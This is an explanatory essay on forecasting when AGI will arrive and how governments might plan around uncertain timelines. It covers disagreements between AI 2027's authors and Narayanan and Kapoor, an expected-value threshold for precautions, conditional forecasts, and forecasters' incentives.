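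In November 2025, people with very different expectations about AI worked out what they agreed on. Three of the people behind *AI 2027* had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet. They expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another fifty years. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that both sides wanted AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

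They still disagree about more burdensome measures. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development. Both sides can also be wrong where they agree. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful after the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

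The simple calculation assumes that the precaution works and does no harm. If it has only a probability *e* of working, and does harm *H* whatever happens, it is worthwhile when:

*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*e* × *L*)

If the 1-unit precaution has a 40% chance of working, the threshold rises from 1% to 2.5%, and the forecaster who says 2% should now reject it. If it also does 4 units of harm, the threshold rises to 12.5%. Regulation could do such harm by burdening small companies more than large ones or by discouraging research. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. If a precaution makes the disaster more likely, no probability can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development probably do this, so a higher forecast alone would not change their minds.

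The arrival date of AGI matters when a precaution takes time to prepare. For example, a safety institute that needs five years to become useful will not help if AGI arrives in three.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. If it were a million units instead of 100, the 20-unit precaution would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%. Some people assign human extinction a loss this large because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. By this reasoning, almost any precaution that might help is worthwhile, and it hardly matters whose forecast the government uses.

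### Preparing for several dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios rather than to pick a year to plan around. Planners should concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation, as they do with a possible conflict over Taiwan. Probability still matters, because nobody can prepare for everything and planners have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough.

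Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other choices depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make most sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change is slow.

Sarma and colleagues also want different policies to respond to different events. Security policy should respond when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Employment policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so the help will come too late if they start only when jobs disappear. Support for research and training should continue steadily whatever the forecasts.

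They suggest concrete triggers for revising these plans. If AI systems complete software projects of several weeks without help, or automate more than half of AI research, that would be a reason to reconsider plans that assume AGI is far away. But Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations without much change in policy, and experts often disagree about what a new result means.

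Leaving the response open lets officials adapt to circumstances but also keep postponing action. The second trigger is hard to use now because estimates of AI's contribution to AI research still rely heavily on judgement and confidential data. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of their recommended preparations won't be ready in time.

### Forecasts that change the date

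A forecast can affect when AGI arrives. Predicting an early date may attract money and researchers, which could bring AGI closer, or it may lead alarmed governments to impose restrictions that delay it.

Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a precedent. It began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially, and chip companies later used it to plan their research and investment. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to keep up with the curve or fall behind. AGI is a less precise target because companies don't agree on what it is, whereas they can count the components on a chip.

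People can also use an early date to argue for delay. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. It urges people without technical roles in AI safety to drop work that won't pay off within 6 to 12 months and instead press AI companies and governments for a slowdown or pause. If superintelligence is much further away, people who follow this advice may abandon slower projects that would have been useful, though those projects would come too late anyway if Jurkovic is right.

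If the campaign succeeds, superintelligence won't arrive in 2028, and the forecast may look wrong even if it correctly described what would have happened otherwise. To avoid this confusion, a forecaster can give separate probabilities for different policies. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without restrictions and a 10% chance with them, and that the forecaster thinks governments are 40% likely to impose them. The overall forecast is:

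0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

A government that considers 40% tolerable and therefore decides against restrictions now faces a 60% chance.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid to illustrate the same mistake. If everyone expects a mission to deflect it, the forecast chance of a collision may be close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the mission. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because a government can't tell from a single probability what its own actions would change.

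### Who gains from an early or late date?

Researchers had reasons to promote AI long before there were AI companies. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the term comes from a funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and says it was a marketing term from the start. Leaders of AI companies now have much more to gain, because predicting that AGI will arrive soon can help them raise money and recruit staff. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) that companies that have promised AGI within a few years have strong incentives to declare that some system qualifies as AGI.

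These leaders also see new AI systems before anyone else, and Todd found that their recent forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic. An incentive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a leader would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were that close, and 80% of the time if it weren't. After hearing the prediction, a listener who started at 50% should move only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

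Safety organisations can also benefit from early dates, because urgency attracts donors and attention. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high estimate of the danger has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves more weight. Asterisk reports that after publishing *AI 2027*, its three forecasters moved their median dates later by two to four years, although this made their best-known scenario look less likely.

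Sceptics also have reputations and projects to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor named their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after their thesis, and plan to publish a book about that thesis in 2027. The book would be hard to defend if AGI transformed the economy before then.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Yet they had language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic draft most of their review, with humans directing the work and checking the facts. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it shows how difficult complete independence has become.

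### Is the arrival of AGI the right event to forecast?

Someone can expect rapid progress in AI and still think that a date for AGI has little use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology will. They announced this position in November 2026 along with STABL, a new research organisation that will study these limits.

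Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether computer simulations or regulatory reform could make testing faster, while some people simply conclude from the delay that little will change. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the year AGI first exists is a poor guide to when patients will benefit, which depends partly on what regulators do before then.

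In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it affected the world at once. They think neither will be true of AGI, so an announcement that it exists should not change anyone's plans. According to *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI's contract had a clause that depended on AGI being declared, but they replaced it with a fixed date in 2032.

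The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption will depend on the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. AI companies face even fewer obstacles, since they can use a new model in their own research immediately. AI's small effect on GDP and employment so far does not settle the dispute, because both sides agreed in 2025 that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI arrived.

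Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, it matters whether strong AGI is five years away or fifty. They accept that this view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and they want early warning of AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

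Few decisions depend directly on when AGI arrives. A biosecurity agency needs to know when AI could help someone make a pathogen, which may happen well before AGI. An employment ministry needs to know when companies will replace workers with AI, which may happen years before or after AGI. Both would learn more from forecasts of those events than from a more precise date for AGI.
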